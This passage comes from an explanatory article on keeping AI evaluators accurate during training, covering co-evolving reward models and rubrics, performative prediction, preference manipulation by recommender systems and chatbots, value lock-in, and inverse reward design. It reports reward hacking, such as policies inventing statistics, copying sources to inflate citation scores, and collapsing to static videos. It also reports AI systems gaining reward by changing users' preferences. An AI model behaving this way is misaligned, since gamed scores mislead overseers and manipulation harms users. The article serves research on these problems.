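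Sipper and colleagues also had to decide which objective functions should survive. They first favoured those whose scores matched the controllers' actual distance from the exit, but this brought back the original trap. The final version selects objective functions for being different from one another, whether or not they lead to good controllers. They say it is unclear what would be a good measure of an objective function's success.

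Novelty search can fail too, as it did in 98% of runs on the harder maze. It doesn't reward reaching the exit, so nothing keeps the search there once it arrives. Within each round, Digital Red Queen selects for both diversity and performance, using a method called MAP-Elites. It sorts warriors by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and keeps the best of each kind, so a warrior competes for a place only with others that behave like it. When Kumar and colleagues made all the warriors compete for a single place, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

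### Cycles, one-sided contests and missing yardsticks

When each new program trains only against the latest champion, the winners can repeat in a cycle. If the champion always plays rock, the next three will play paper, scissors and rock. Each beats its predecessor, but after three rounds the search is back where it began, much as the lizards' throat colours return.

Kumar and colleagues counted the trios of warriors in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. When each round used up to ten past champions instead of one, a new warrior could no longer succeed while losing to the older ones, and the number of these cycles across all runs fell by 77%.

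However, keeping all earlier opponents reduces the influence of each new one on the search. The latest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of 50 in the fiftieth. Kumar and colleagues point out that the conditions for success therefore change less with each round. A developer who expects new kinds of attack may want to give recent opponents extra weight, at the risk of more cycles.

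Contestants can also become too unevenly matched to learn from each other. A beginner who plays chess only against a grandmaster loses whatever she tries, so she can't tell from the results which of her ideas were better, and the grandmaster learns nothing from winning. The Core War formula reduces this problem because a warrior that survives longer scores more even if it loses. Keeping old champions as opponents also helps, since a newcomer with no chance against the latest champion may still outlast some of the earlier ones.

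Progress is hard to measure when the opponents keep changing. If both sides improve equally, their scores against each other stay level, just as they would if neither had improved. Lenski's laboratory solved this by freezing the ancestral bacteria, and Kumar and colleagues used the 317 human-written warriors. These fixed benchmarks do no harm as long as the researchers use them only to measure. If Kumar and colleagues began choosing warriors by their results against those 317, the search could produce warriors fitted to that list, just as the specialists were fitted to their single opponents.

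Measuring a warrior this way also takes a lot of computation, because each one must fight 317 battles of 80,000 steps. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the result from a warrior's source code. The model explained about 46% of the variation among warriors it had not been fitted to, and they suggest that a better version might replace some of the battles. A search that relied on such predictions would again be optimising a proxy.

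## Can the evaluator be updated along with the system it trains?

The bakery's straight line predicted a rating of 17 for a cake with 500 grams of sugar. Suppose the bakery bakes that cake and customers rate it 5. This one new rating is enough to correct the proxy, because a parabola through it and the old ratings (5 at 100 grams, 8 at 200) peaks at 300 grams, the amount customers actually like best.

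Developers can repair an AI evaluator in the same way. They train the policy against the current evaluator for a while, sample the policy's new outputs, gather fresh evidence of their quality, revise the evaluator, and repeat. Each revision corrects the evaluator on the kind of output the policy has just started to produce.

Whether the loop corrects a mistake depends on where the new evidence comes from. If the bakery had recorded the line's own prediction of 17 as the new cake's rating, every step would still have run, but the mistake would have remained.

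### Fresh labels for new answers

In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the chatbot's latest answers in each round, and developers train a new reward model on those choices. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small language model. Each round added preference labels for 1,000 prompts and then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced the human judges with a much larger reward model, which also measured the true quality of the answers.

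In the first round, quality collapsed once training had moved the chatbot far from its starting policy. By the fourth round, the chatbot could move just as far and still score well. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The most successful version kept all the old labels, so its last reward model had four times as much data as its first. But the collapse also disappeared when Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model on only the newest labels. This kept the number of labels the same as in the first round and changed only the answers they covered. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports a similar result for an evaluator that writes rubrics. Training it on the current policy's answers improved it more, while further training on an earlier policy's answers could make it worse.

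Correcting the evaluator doesn't necessarily correct a system it has already trained. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the chatbot from its original weights in every round. When they continued from the previous round's chatbot, it failed to recover from its earlier overoptimisation, partly because its answers had become less varied. Restarting avoids this problem but also discards useful training.

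The labels in this experiment came from the same model that measured success, so they were correct by definition. Human labellers make mistakes, and a persuasive chatbot could mislead them. The experiment therefore shows how much fresh labels can help when they are reliable.

### A checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer

In mathematics, a program can supply some of the labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Math-Verify, which compares an answer's final result with a known solution. In a test, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct (96%). But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct answers (63%), because it often rejects correct results in an unexpected format. Cooper therefore relies on the program mainly to identify correct answers.

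In Cooper, the policy writes 16 answers to each question. A reward model scores them using the known solution, and training makes the policy more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones. Cooper then picks one answer that Math-Verify accepts and has a language model rewrite it to end in a wrong result. Once Math-Verify has rejected the rewrite, Cooper trains the reward model to score the original higher. If Cooper can't produce a valid pair, it skips that question.

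Hong and colleagues trained two small language models this way and tested them on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Math-Verify's fixed rules | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Cooper | 58.05% | 34.88% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. By the end of training, accuracy was far lower still. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

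The policy could keep exploiting the same mistakes in the fixed reward model, whereas Cooper's reward model was updated during training and had a chance to correct its mistakes. Test accuracy alone would not have predicted a difference in how well the two worked, since the fixed model had judged 89.4% of answers correctly on a standard test and Cooper's stayed close to 89.7% throughout training.

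Math-Verify's rules never changed either, yet the policy improved steadily under them. Most of its errors came from rejecting correct answers, which can slow learning but doesn't reward a policy for being wrong. Accepting wrong answers is the dangerous kind of error, and Math-Verify makes few of those. So the safety of a fixed evaluator depends on the kinds of errors it makes as well as the number.

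Cooper beat the fixed rules by only half a percentage point. When Hong and colleagues rounded its rewards to 0 or 1, like those of Math-Verify, the Qwen model scored 57.15%, slightly below its result with the rules. Updating the reward model kept it from failing, but training with it worked little better than training with a good rule-based checker.

### Rubrics that change during training

A long research report has no single correct result that a program can check. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model to search the web and write such reports, using rubrics that changed as it learned. Before training, they searched for documents on each question and had a language model write an initial rubric from them. This rubric stayed in use throughout training. At every training step, the language model also compared the latest answers from the model being trained and added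 new criteria.

A language model can add new criteria to the rubric. Some reward useful information that the rubric had missed, and others penalise tricks. For example, a policy may copy passages word for word from its sources to raise its citation score, and the language model can then add a criterion that penalises copying.

To limit the number of added criteria, Shao and colleagues drop any on which all the answers score the same, and keep those with the widest spread of scores. The reason is a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Cooper also uses. It judges each answer against the others to the same question:

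advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages run from about −1.3 to 1.3. If all four score 0.9, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

Without the added criteria, the model's average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, those based on an initial web search raised a model's score from 54.7 to 56.7, while those written without a search raised it to only 55.6.

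A criterion can produce a wide spread of scores while measuring something unimportant, such as the number of headings. Dropping a criterion that every answer meets is also risky, because the policy may stop meeting it once it no longer earns points. The permanent rubric protects against part of this risk.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, compared DR Tulu's method with their own on roleplay, in which a chatbot plays a character. DR Tulu's method produced more than twice as much variance in rewards, yet the chatbot's quality score fell slightly, from 60.9 before training to 59.6 after. Li and colleagues describe using a version of DR Tulu's method that drew its extra criteria from the chatbot's own answers, so the comparison doesn't test the web searches that DR Tulu also uses.

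EvoRS can revise both the criteria and how they determine the reward. Suppose an answer full of invented statistics scores 9 out of 10 on each of nine criteria. Adding a tenth criterion for reliable sources, with a score of 0, only lowers the average to 8.1. A separate penalty for inventing facts could lower the reward much more.

Every five training steps, a designer program based on a language model searches recent answers and their scores for a fault in the reward system. If it finds one, it proposes several repairs. EvoRS then rescores the same answers with the current system and with each repaired version. It adopts a repair only if the new scores correct the faulty cases, leave the sound ones unchanged and still distinguish between answers to the same question.

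| Reward system | Roleplay | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.9 | 54.9 |
| One fixed rubric for the whole task | 59.9 | 56.3 |
| A fixed rubric for each question | 60.0 | 56.5 |
| EvoRS, revising only the criteria | 61.2 | 56.6 |
| EvoRS's final system, fixed from the start | 60.6 | 56.3 |
| Full EvoRS | 65.7 | 57.0 |

The final reward system did much worse when Li and colleagues used it from the beginning. An untrained policy may fail the stricter checks so uniformly that it learns little from them, or any fixed reward system may give the policy time to find the system's weaknesses. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it counts against the idea that developers just need a better rubric at the outset.

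The benefit of EvoRS varied widely. In writing, it beat the better fixed rubric by only half a point. In roleplay, training with EvoRS raised the smaller policy's score by 4.8 points, but when Li and colleagues used a policy with twice as many parameters, the gain was 1.8 points.

All these scores come from three language models acting as judges. None of them supplied the training rewards, but they may still favour the same kinds of answers as the model that did. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, a panel of three leading models reversed its overall preference when it no longer had the rubric. Li and colleagues also counted known reward-hacking patterns, using a list hidden from the designer program. On writing tasks, these patterns appeared in 7.7% of answers before training, 14–15% after training with fixed rubrics, and 6.5% after EvoRS. These counts are better evidence than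 the quality scores alone, because the designer couldn't tailor its repairs to the list.

### When evaluator and policy share a mistake

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots. Suppose a language model writes rubrics by comparing a chatbot's answers about medicines. Answers with exact percentages look better researched, so the model adds a criterion that rewards them. The chatbot learns to include more percentages and invents the ones it doesn't know. At the next comparison, the answers with the most percentages again look best. The chatbot's answers now fully satisfy the rubric, and only someone who looks up the figures will notice that some are invented.

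A video experiment shows that updating the evaluator frequently doesn't always prevent collapse. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, trained a video generator with a reward model that scores videos while they are still partly noise. When the reward model was fixed, the average score it gave rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while the share of videos with clear movement fell from 68% to 28%.

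Su and colleagues then kept retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos. The share of videos with clear movement rose to 84% in one run and 90% in another, but later fell to 17% and 19%. The generator had converged on nearly static videos, which score well for consistency because little changes from one frame to the next.

Part of the trouble was the generator's target, a score of 0.9. The reward model could barely tell generated videos from real ones and gave both about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and training never stopped pushing it. CORE instead compares each generated video with a real one that people preferred for the same prompt. The reward part of the generator's loss is

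max(0, score of real video − score of generated video)

This part of the loss is zero once the generated video scores as well as the real one, which happened in 44% of the generator's training steps. Another part keeps the generated video's features close to those of the real one. CORE also trains the reward model to rank preferred real videos above less popular ones. Otherwise the reward model could succeed just by learning to spot generated videos, without learning what makes a video good.

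In the most direct comparison, Su and colleagues started several versions from the same checkpoint and changed only the generator's objective. When the generator aimed for a target score of 0.9, the share of videos with clear movement ended at 57%. The share ended at 69% when the generator only had to match the real video's score, and at 82% to 85% when it also had to keep its features close to the real video's. The reward model was updated throughout in every version, so the difference came from tying the generator to real videos.

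However, the comparison covered only a short stretch of training, and the runs that collapsed had also looked healthy for a few hundred steps. Imaging quality was lower than before training, and the generator tended to copy the camera and object movements of the real videos. Copying may be acceptable when good examples exist, but it limits a system that is meant to surpass them.

### Letting the evaluator rank but not accept

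Even an evaluator that developers keep revising will sometimes be wrong. Janus, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced with their fluorescent-protein example, limits the harm from such errors by relying less on the proxy. It is for problems such as finding a fast way to charge a battery, where one real test can take hours or days.

In Janus, a language model writes candidate programs and smaller programs that predict how well the candidates will do. The predictions influence only which candidates Janus tests first. A candidate has to pass a real test before it can become the current best or a parent of later candidates.

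An overrated candidate therefore wastes one test, and the result helps correct the proxy. An underrated candidate is a harder problem because it might never be tested. Janus gives some priority to candidates that are unusual or hard to predict, and it periodically tests new candidates without ranking them.

Janus also keeps track of which proxies work well for which kinds of candidate. It calculates a proxy's credit for each kind as

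credit = (1 − α) × general score + α × local record

with α = n/(n + κ), where n is the number of tested candidates of that kind that the proxy helped to promote. If κ is 5, five results give the local record half the weight, and 20 give it four-fifths. A good reputation from earlier candidates therefore counts for less as evidence about the new ones comes in.

The general score depends mainly on whether a proxy picks out the best candidates, rather than on its average error. When Liu and colleagues ranked proxies by how well they agreed with the test results across the whole archive, the final improvement fell by 38% on an optical-device problem and 3% on a network problem.

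Across five design problems, Janus needed an average of 59.1% fewer real tests to reach 99% of the improvement that a search without evolving proxies made with its full budget. On the battery problem, it needed 32 tests instead of 82. The reduction ranged from 17% on the optical device to 83% on a delivery-planning problem. These averages come from only three runs of each method per problem.

The "real" tests in these experiments were themselves detailed simulations. A charging method that exploited an error in the battery simulator would pass, so Janus protects against errors in its proxies but not in the final test.

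Developers can't apply this safeguard to every answer in reinforcement learning, because each reward changes the policy's weights straight away. But they could apply it to whole versions of a model, by training each version with an evaluator that takes few resources to run and keeping it only if it passes an independent test.

### What each safeguard can catch

The methods use different evidence to keep their evaluators tied to the truth.

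| Method | What changes | What it is checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated feedback | Reward model, once per round | New preference labels |
| Cooper | Reward model, at every training step | Known solutions and Math-Verify |
| DR Tulu | Some rubric criteria, at every step | Documents from web searches |
| EvoRS | Criteria and scoring, every five steps at most | Recorded answers |
| CORE | Reward model, several times per generator step | Real videos and people's preferences |
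| Janus | Ranking programs, as test results arrive | Real tests |

Fresh human labels can correct any fault that people notice, including ones nobody anticipated, but labellers would catch the invented percentages only if they looked them up. Labels also take time to collect, and Su and colleagues' generator moved beyond its reward model's training data within a few hundred updates. Updating the evaluator after every few labels would reduce the delay, but it would then copy more of the labellers' accidental errors, much as the bakery's program went wrong by following each day's sales too closely.

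A verifiable check doesn't depend on how convincing an answer sounds, so a wrong result can't pass just because the policy produces it and the reward model scores it highly. But the check can still miss errors in anything it doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that checks only the final result can't distinguish a valid argument from an invented one that reaches the same result.

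Replaying recorded cases catches repairs that break something that used to work. In EvoRS, removing the option to reject every proposed repair lowered the roleplay score from 65.7 to 63.9. But if the designer program judges a faulty answer to be sound, the replay will preserve that error. Human labels on the recorded cases would help, as long as developers kept adding cases, since those from the start of training can't reveal a trick that the policy learned later.

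Developers can also watch for signs that the loop is breaking down. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a single model alternated between learning to answer questions and learning to write rubrics. Through step 800, all the answers to a question earned the same reward in 27–32% of cases. By step 1,000 that share had risen to 44%, even though the rubrics had improved. Either the rubrics were missing real differences between answers or the answers had become too alike, and developers can't tell which from the rewards alone.

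*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) describes another possible warning sign in agents that learn alongside a library of skills. As training went on, an agent succeeded more often with its own library, but small changes to the library hurt its performance more. A chatbot might come to depend on its evaluator in a similar way. Developers could check for this by occasionally scoring its answers with an evaluator that had no part in its training.

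## What if people's wishes change, or the system changes them?

People who eat very sweet cakes every week may get used to them. When the bakery asks customers to rate its latest cakes, it assumes that its earlier cakes haven't changed their tastes. Suppose customers who used to like 300 grams of sugar best prefer 400 after a year of sweeter cakes. Their new ratings are honest, and a proxy fitted to them will be accurate, but the bakery's recipes helped to create the preference for 400 grams.

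Updating an evaluator from human feedback can therefore reward a system for changing people's preferences. If the system is rewarded for satisfying their current preferences, it can score higher by serving them better or by making their preferences easier to satisfy. The second can happen without anyone intending it. For example, if a video site's program tries many kinds of recommendation and keeps whatever increases viewing, it will keep some that work by changing viewers' tastes.

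### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it forecasts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a music service predicts how many hours of jazz a listener will play each week, and recommends more jazz when the prediction is higher. The listener actually plays

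1 + 0.5 × (last prediction)

hours. The service starts by predicting 0, and the listener plays 1 hour. It retrains on that result and predicts 1, and the listener plays 1.5. The next results are 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2. A prediction of 2 is exactly right, so retraining no longer changes it. An engineer would see the error halve each time, although half of the final listening exists only because the service predicted it.

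If the feedback factor is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the results are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1, and they keep growing. Each retraining makes the error larger. With a factor of exactly 1, listening grows by an hour with each retraining, so no prediction is right.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, and its slope can't change faster than β as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, as in the first jazz example.

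Abrupt reactions can prevent convergence too. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a jam, and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts clear traffic. If the app always predicts the same traffic as the day before, it will be wrong every day. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining converges for a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds.

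A stable point need not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to a news site that predicts whether readers will open sports stories. Suppose that when the site predicts 50% for everyone, sports fans open 70% of the stories and other readers open 30%. The site displays a story more prominently when it predicts a higher rate, so each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50% moves the actual rate a quarter of a percentage point in the same direction.

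Retraining settles at a prediction of 76.7% for fans, which matches the rate it produces. A prediction of 90% would produce a rate of only 80%, yet its average squared error would be lower (0.170 instead of 0.179). The higher prediction would overstate how much fans like sport, but it would also make their choices more one-sided and so easier to predict. The same happens in reverse with the other readers. The most accurate model therefore pushes the two groups further apart, whether or not either group benefits.

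The stable model is close to the most accurate one when people respond only weakly to predictions. In a simulation based on credit records, loan applicants adjusted two details of their finances to suit a bank's model. Retraining settled near the most accurate model when applicants responded weakly, but oscillated when they responded strongly.

### When changing the user pays

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this problem from predictions to preferences. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the outside world, s, and the person, with probability

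T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same person may score the same action differently before and after a change.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and would not want to even if he later became a believer. Once he is a believer, he wants to see them all the time. The first exposure earns −100 from the original Bob, and each later one earns +100 from the new Bob. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, its total after H steps is

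−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

The total score is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, a system that plans more than two steps ahead scores highest by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two cognitive states and no way back to the first. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait is a good strategy for a system that counts only the next click, but not for one that also considers users' later disappointment. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

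You can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. The same scores could describe someone who hates his first running lesson but loves every later one, and most people would be grateful to that coach. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story in this way can change our judgement even though the mathematics stays the same. A designer therefore has to decide which changes to people's wishes are legitimate, rather than leave that to the optimiser.

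### The earlier self or the later self?

Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant can respect her earlier request or her later one, but not both. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
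|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keeps the person to old wishes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still reward influence |
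| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Permits clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

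An assistant that relies on a person's earlier self can still have a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but would hate being one. An assistant that serves the original Derek will encourage him to write and to keep writing, even though the poet he becomes scores every day at −10. The rule permits this influence because the original Derek's wishes call for an action that changes him.

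Relying on the final self's wishes is even more permissive. Under this rule, the system gains by converting Bob even in a single step, because his objection no longer counts once he has changed.

The last rule in the table accepts a policy only if every version of the person would score it at least as highly as doing nothing. From those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This allows a tutor to teach a pupil who would approve both before and after the lessons. It forbids any conspiracy theories for Bob because the original Bob objects, but it would also forbid the running lessons if the numbers were the same.

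Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use some of these rules without saying so. Training a recommender system on clicks resembles real-time reward, because each click is the user's response at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of its finished answers resembles final reward, which creates an incentive to flatter or persuade those people. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it resembles initial reward. These comparisons rely on simplifications, and examples like Bob's show that each rule can fail but don't measure how often.

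### Evidence from recommender systems

Experiments give conflicting results about how recommender systems affect the variety of what people choose. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), recommendations can lead each person to explore more while concentrating demand overall. For example, if ten listeners who each know a different band all discover the same eleventh one, each listener's range grows, but they become more alike. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) cites experiments in which recommendations narrowed people's choices, and others in which the variety of their listening fell over time.

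These studies measure what people consume, which can change while their preferences stay the same. A listener may play more jazz just because it is at the top of the page. But what people try also affects what they learn to like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models this learning and finds that it depends on which things people experience together. If a service always plays a singer with the same guitarist, a listener can't easily tell which of them she enjoys. Another service with a different playlist could leave her with different tastes, even if both recorded her reactions accurately.

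### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that when chatbots and people learn from each other, a population's beliefs can become fixed, including false ones. In their mathematical model, each user estimates an unknown number from private measurements. An AI combines all the users' estimates and reports the result, which each user treats as independent evidence even though it already includes their own earlier estimate. Users therefore count their own evidence twice and become overconfident, and the AI then learns from their overconfident estimates.

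The group settles on a false value with certainty if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each user, and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives the AI. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and everyone eventually finds the truth. With both at 0.2, it is 4. The product works like the feedback factor in the jazz example. Above 1, the group's confidence in its early, partly accidental estimates grows faster than new evidence can correct them.

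The condition looks easy to meet with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's view less weight in a larger group. Fact-checking and AI abilities not learned from people may also make lock-in less likely. The theorem concerns a quantity with a true value, so it applies more directly to factual beliefs than to tastes or moral values.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the same model generated everyone's responses, including the authority's, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's biases. The simulated people also received no new evidence that could have changed their minds.

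To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted concepts from users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They considered diversity high when two concepts picked at random usually came from distant branches, as Buddhism and tax policy might. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

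If a loop exists, a new version trained on recent human data should speed up the loss of diversity. On the main measure, the trend turned abruptly downwards at all three version changes with enough data. But for one GPT-3.5 update, the drop was statistically significant on only two of six measures. Over the whole period, the diversity of users' value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5.

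A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences between them. All six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks and so attract more messages about them. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone may ask about one religion all year without changing their mind about it.

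Research on writing has a similar weakness. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) reviews evidence that language models produce less varied text and can shift users' attitudes, and concludes that the documented harms to diversity outweigh the benefits. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) objects that most studies compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, so they provide little evidence about what people write with AI's help.

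Personalised chatbots might preserve differences between people. In the model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), writers who use a language model may converge on one shared style or keep separate ones, depending on how the system adapts to them. Qiu and colleagues argued in 2025 that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both claims can be true, because people can remain different from one another while each is stuck in their own echo chamber.

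### Should an AI's values stay fixed?

If the bakery scored every future cake by this year's ratings, it would gain nothing from making customers crave sugar. A fixed objective can remove this direct reward for changing people, although Derek's case shows that other reasons can remain. It can also protect people from changes they would have rejected in advance. Alice, for example, asked her assistant to ignore her later requests because she expected to be tempted.

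But Alice may have recovered since then, or learned that her diet was never the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot fitted to his views at the time would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A system permanently fitted to majority opinion in a slave-owning society would have kept defending slavery. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that current alignment methods increase the risk of value lock-in because they ignore how values change over time, and proposes using historical texts to teach AI systems how moral views develop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how a population's norms change when people use AI often. It also warns that methods that don't adapt can lock in values.

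The philosopher William MacAskill fears a more deliberate kind of lock-in. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his argument that people in power could use advanced AI to preserve their values indefinitely, because software can be copied exactly and outlast any machine it runs on. Human rulers die, and their successors often want something else. John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty gives a reason to worry even if those values seem good today. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

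Developers can't avoid lock-in just by updating the system often. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the AI learns from its users at every step, and the group can still become certain of a falsehood. Retraining wouldn't help Bob either, because once he believes the conspiracy theories he will ask for more of them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) mentions that AI systems may push human values in a bad direction or reinforce outdated ones, and a system that learns from opinions it has shaped can do both.

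The bakery could test whether it is changing customers' tastes by giving a random group cakes with less sugar for a year and comparing their tastes with everyone else's. Qiu and colleagues recommend similar experiments for chatbots. AI companies could randomly assign users to different versions, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such trials could show how much a system changes what people want. They would work less well if nearly everyone used chatbots, since people in the comparison group would still talk to people, and read things by people, whose views a chatbot had influenced. Even a perfect trial would not show whether a change was more like Bob's conversion or a runner's new enthusiasm.

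## Can a system act well while treating its objective as uncertain?

The bakery's ratings for cakes with 100 and 200 grams of sugar fit a straight line and a curve that peaks at 300 grams equally well. For a cake with 500 grams, the line predicts a rating of 17 and the curve predicts 5. A program that relied on the line alone would bake that cake, but one that considered both could treat the gap between the predictions as a warning, and stay near 200 grams or ask customers to taste something sweeter.

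The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants AI systems in general to work in the more cautious way. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it as if it were complete and correct. This suits board games, whose rules define success. Elsewhere, people nearly always leave something out, and a more capable machine may even try to stop them from interfering. Russell compares this to genie stories, in which the third wish always undoes the first two.

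In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain about what those preferences are. They would learn these from what people choose, request, command and leave alone.

Uncertainty about an objective makes a difference only if the machine can learn more. Suppose a hotel robot estimates that a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and it earns 10 points for the right drink and none for the wrong one. Either drink earns 5 points on average, so without more information the robot may as well pick either. But if it can ask the guest for a 1-point penalty, asking first earns 9 points.

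### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions that engineers write. It treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, but only in the environments she had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt paths and lawns and writes a reward that works well there. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never considered. A literal optimiser finds no penalty for lava and drives through it. The missing penalty isn't evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava, because her test maps had no lava and a penalty would have changed nothing on them.

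Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she truly values in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)]), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights in the written reward, such as −2 for each cell of grass, w\* is the list of true weights, and M̃ is the training environment. A route is ξ, and φ(ξ) counts its features, such as the number of grass cells. The route's true value, w\* · φ(ξ), is the sum of each count multiplied by its true weight. π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability that a robot with the written reward takes that route, and E averages over the possible routes. The constant β measures the designer's skill. If it is 0, she picks a reward at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks a good one. ∝ means "is proportional to".

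Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some list of weights w is the true one:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward, and φ̃ is the average feature count that the written reward produces in training. Z(w) sums the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from becoming more probable just because it gives every route a high value.

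Suppose Alice can write only two rewards. One penalises grass and sends the robot along six cells of dirt. The other ignores grass and sends it along four cells, three of them grass. If she really wants to deduct 1 point per cell and 2 more for each cell of grass, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −10. With β = 1, she writes the grass penalty with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰), or 98%. If she doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is 12%. Seeing the penalty therefore raises the odds that she minds grass about eightfold.

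Now suppose that she does mind grass, and that lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 points per cell. Neither training route contains lava, so she has a 98% probability of writing the grass penalty in all three cases. The written reward therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of the three lava values.

On a new map, the robot can cross four cells, one of lava and three of dirt, or go around over eight cells of dirt.

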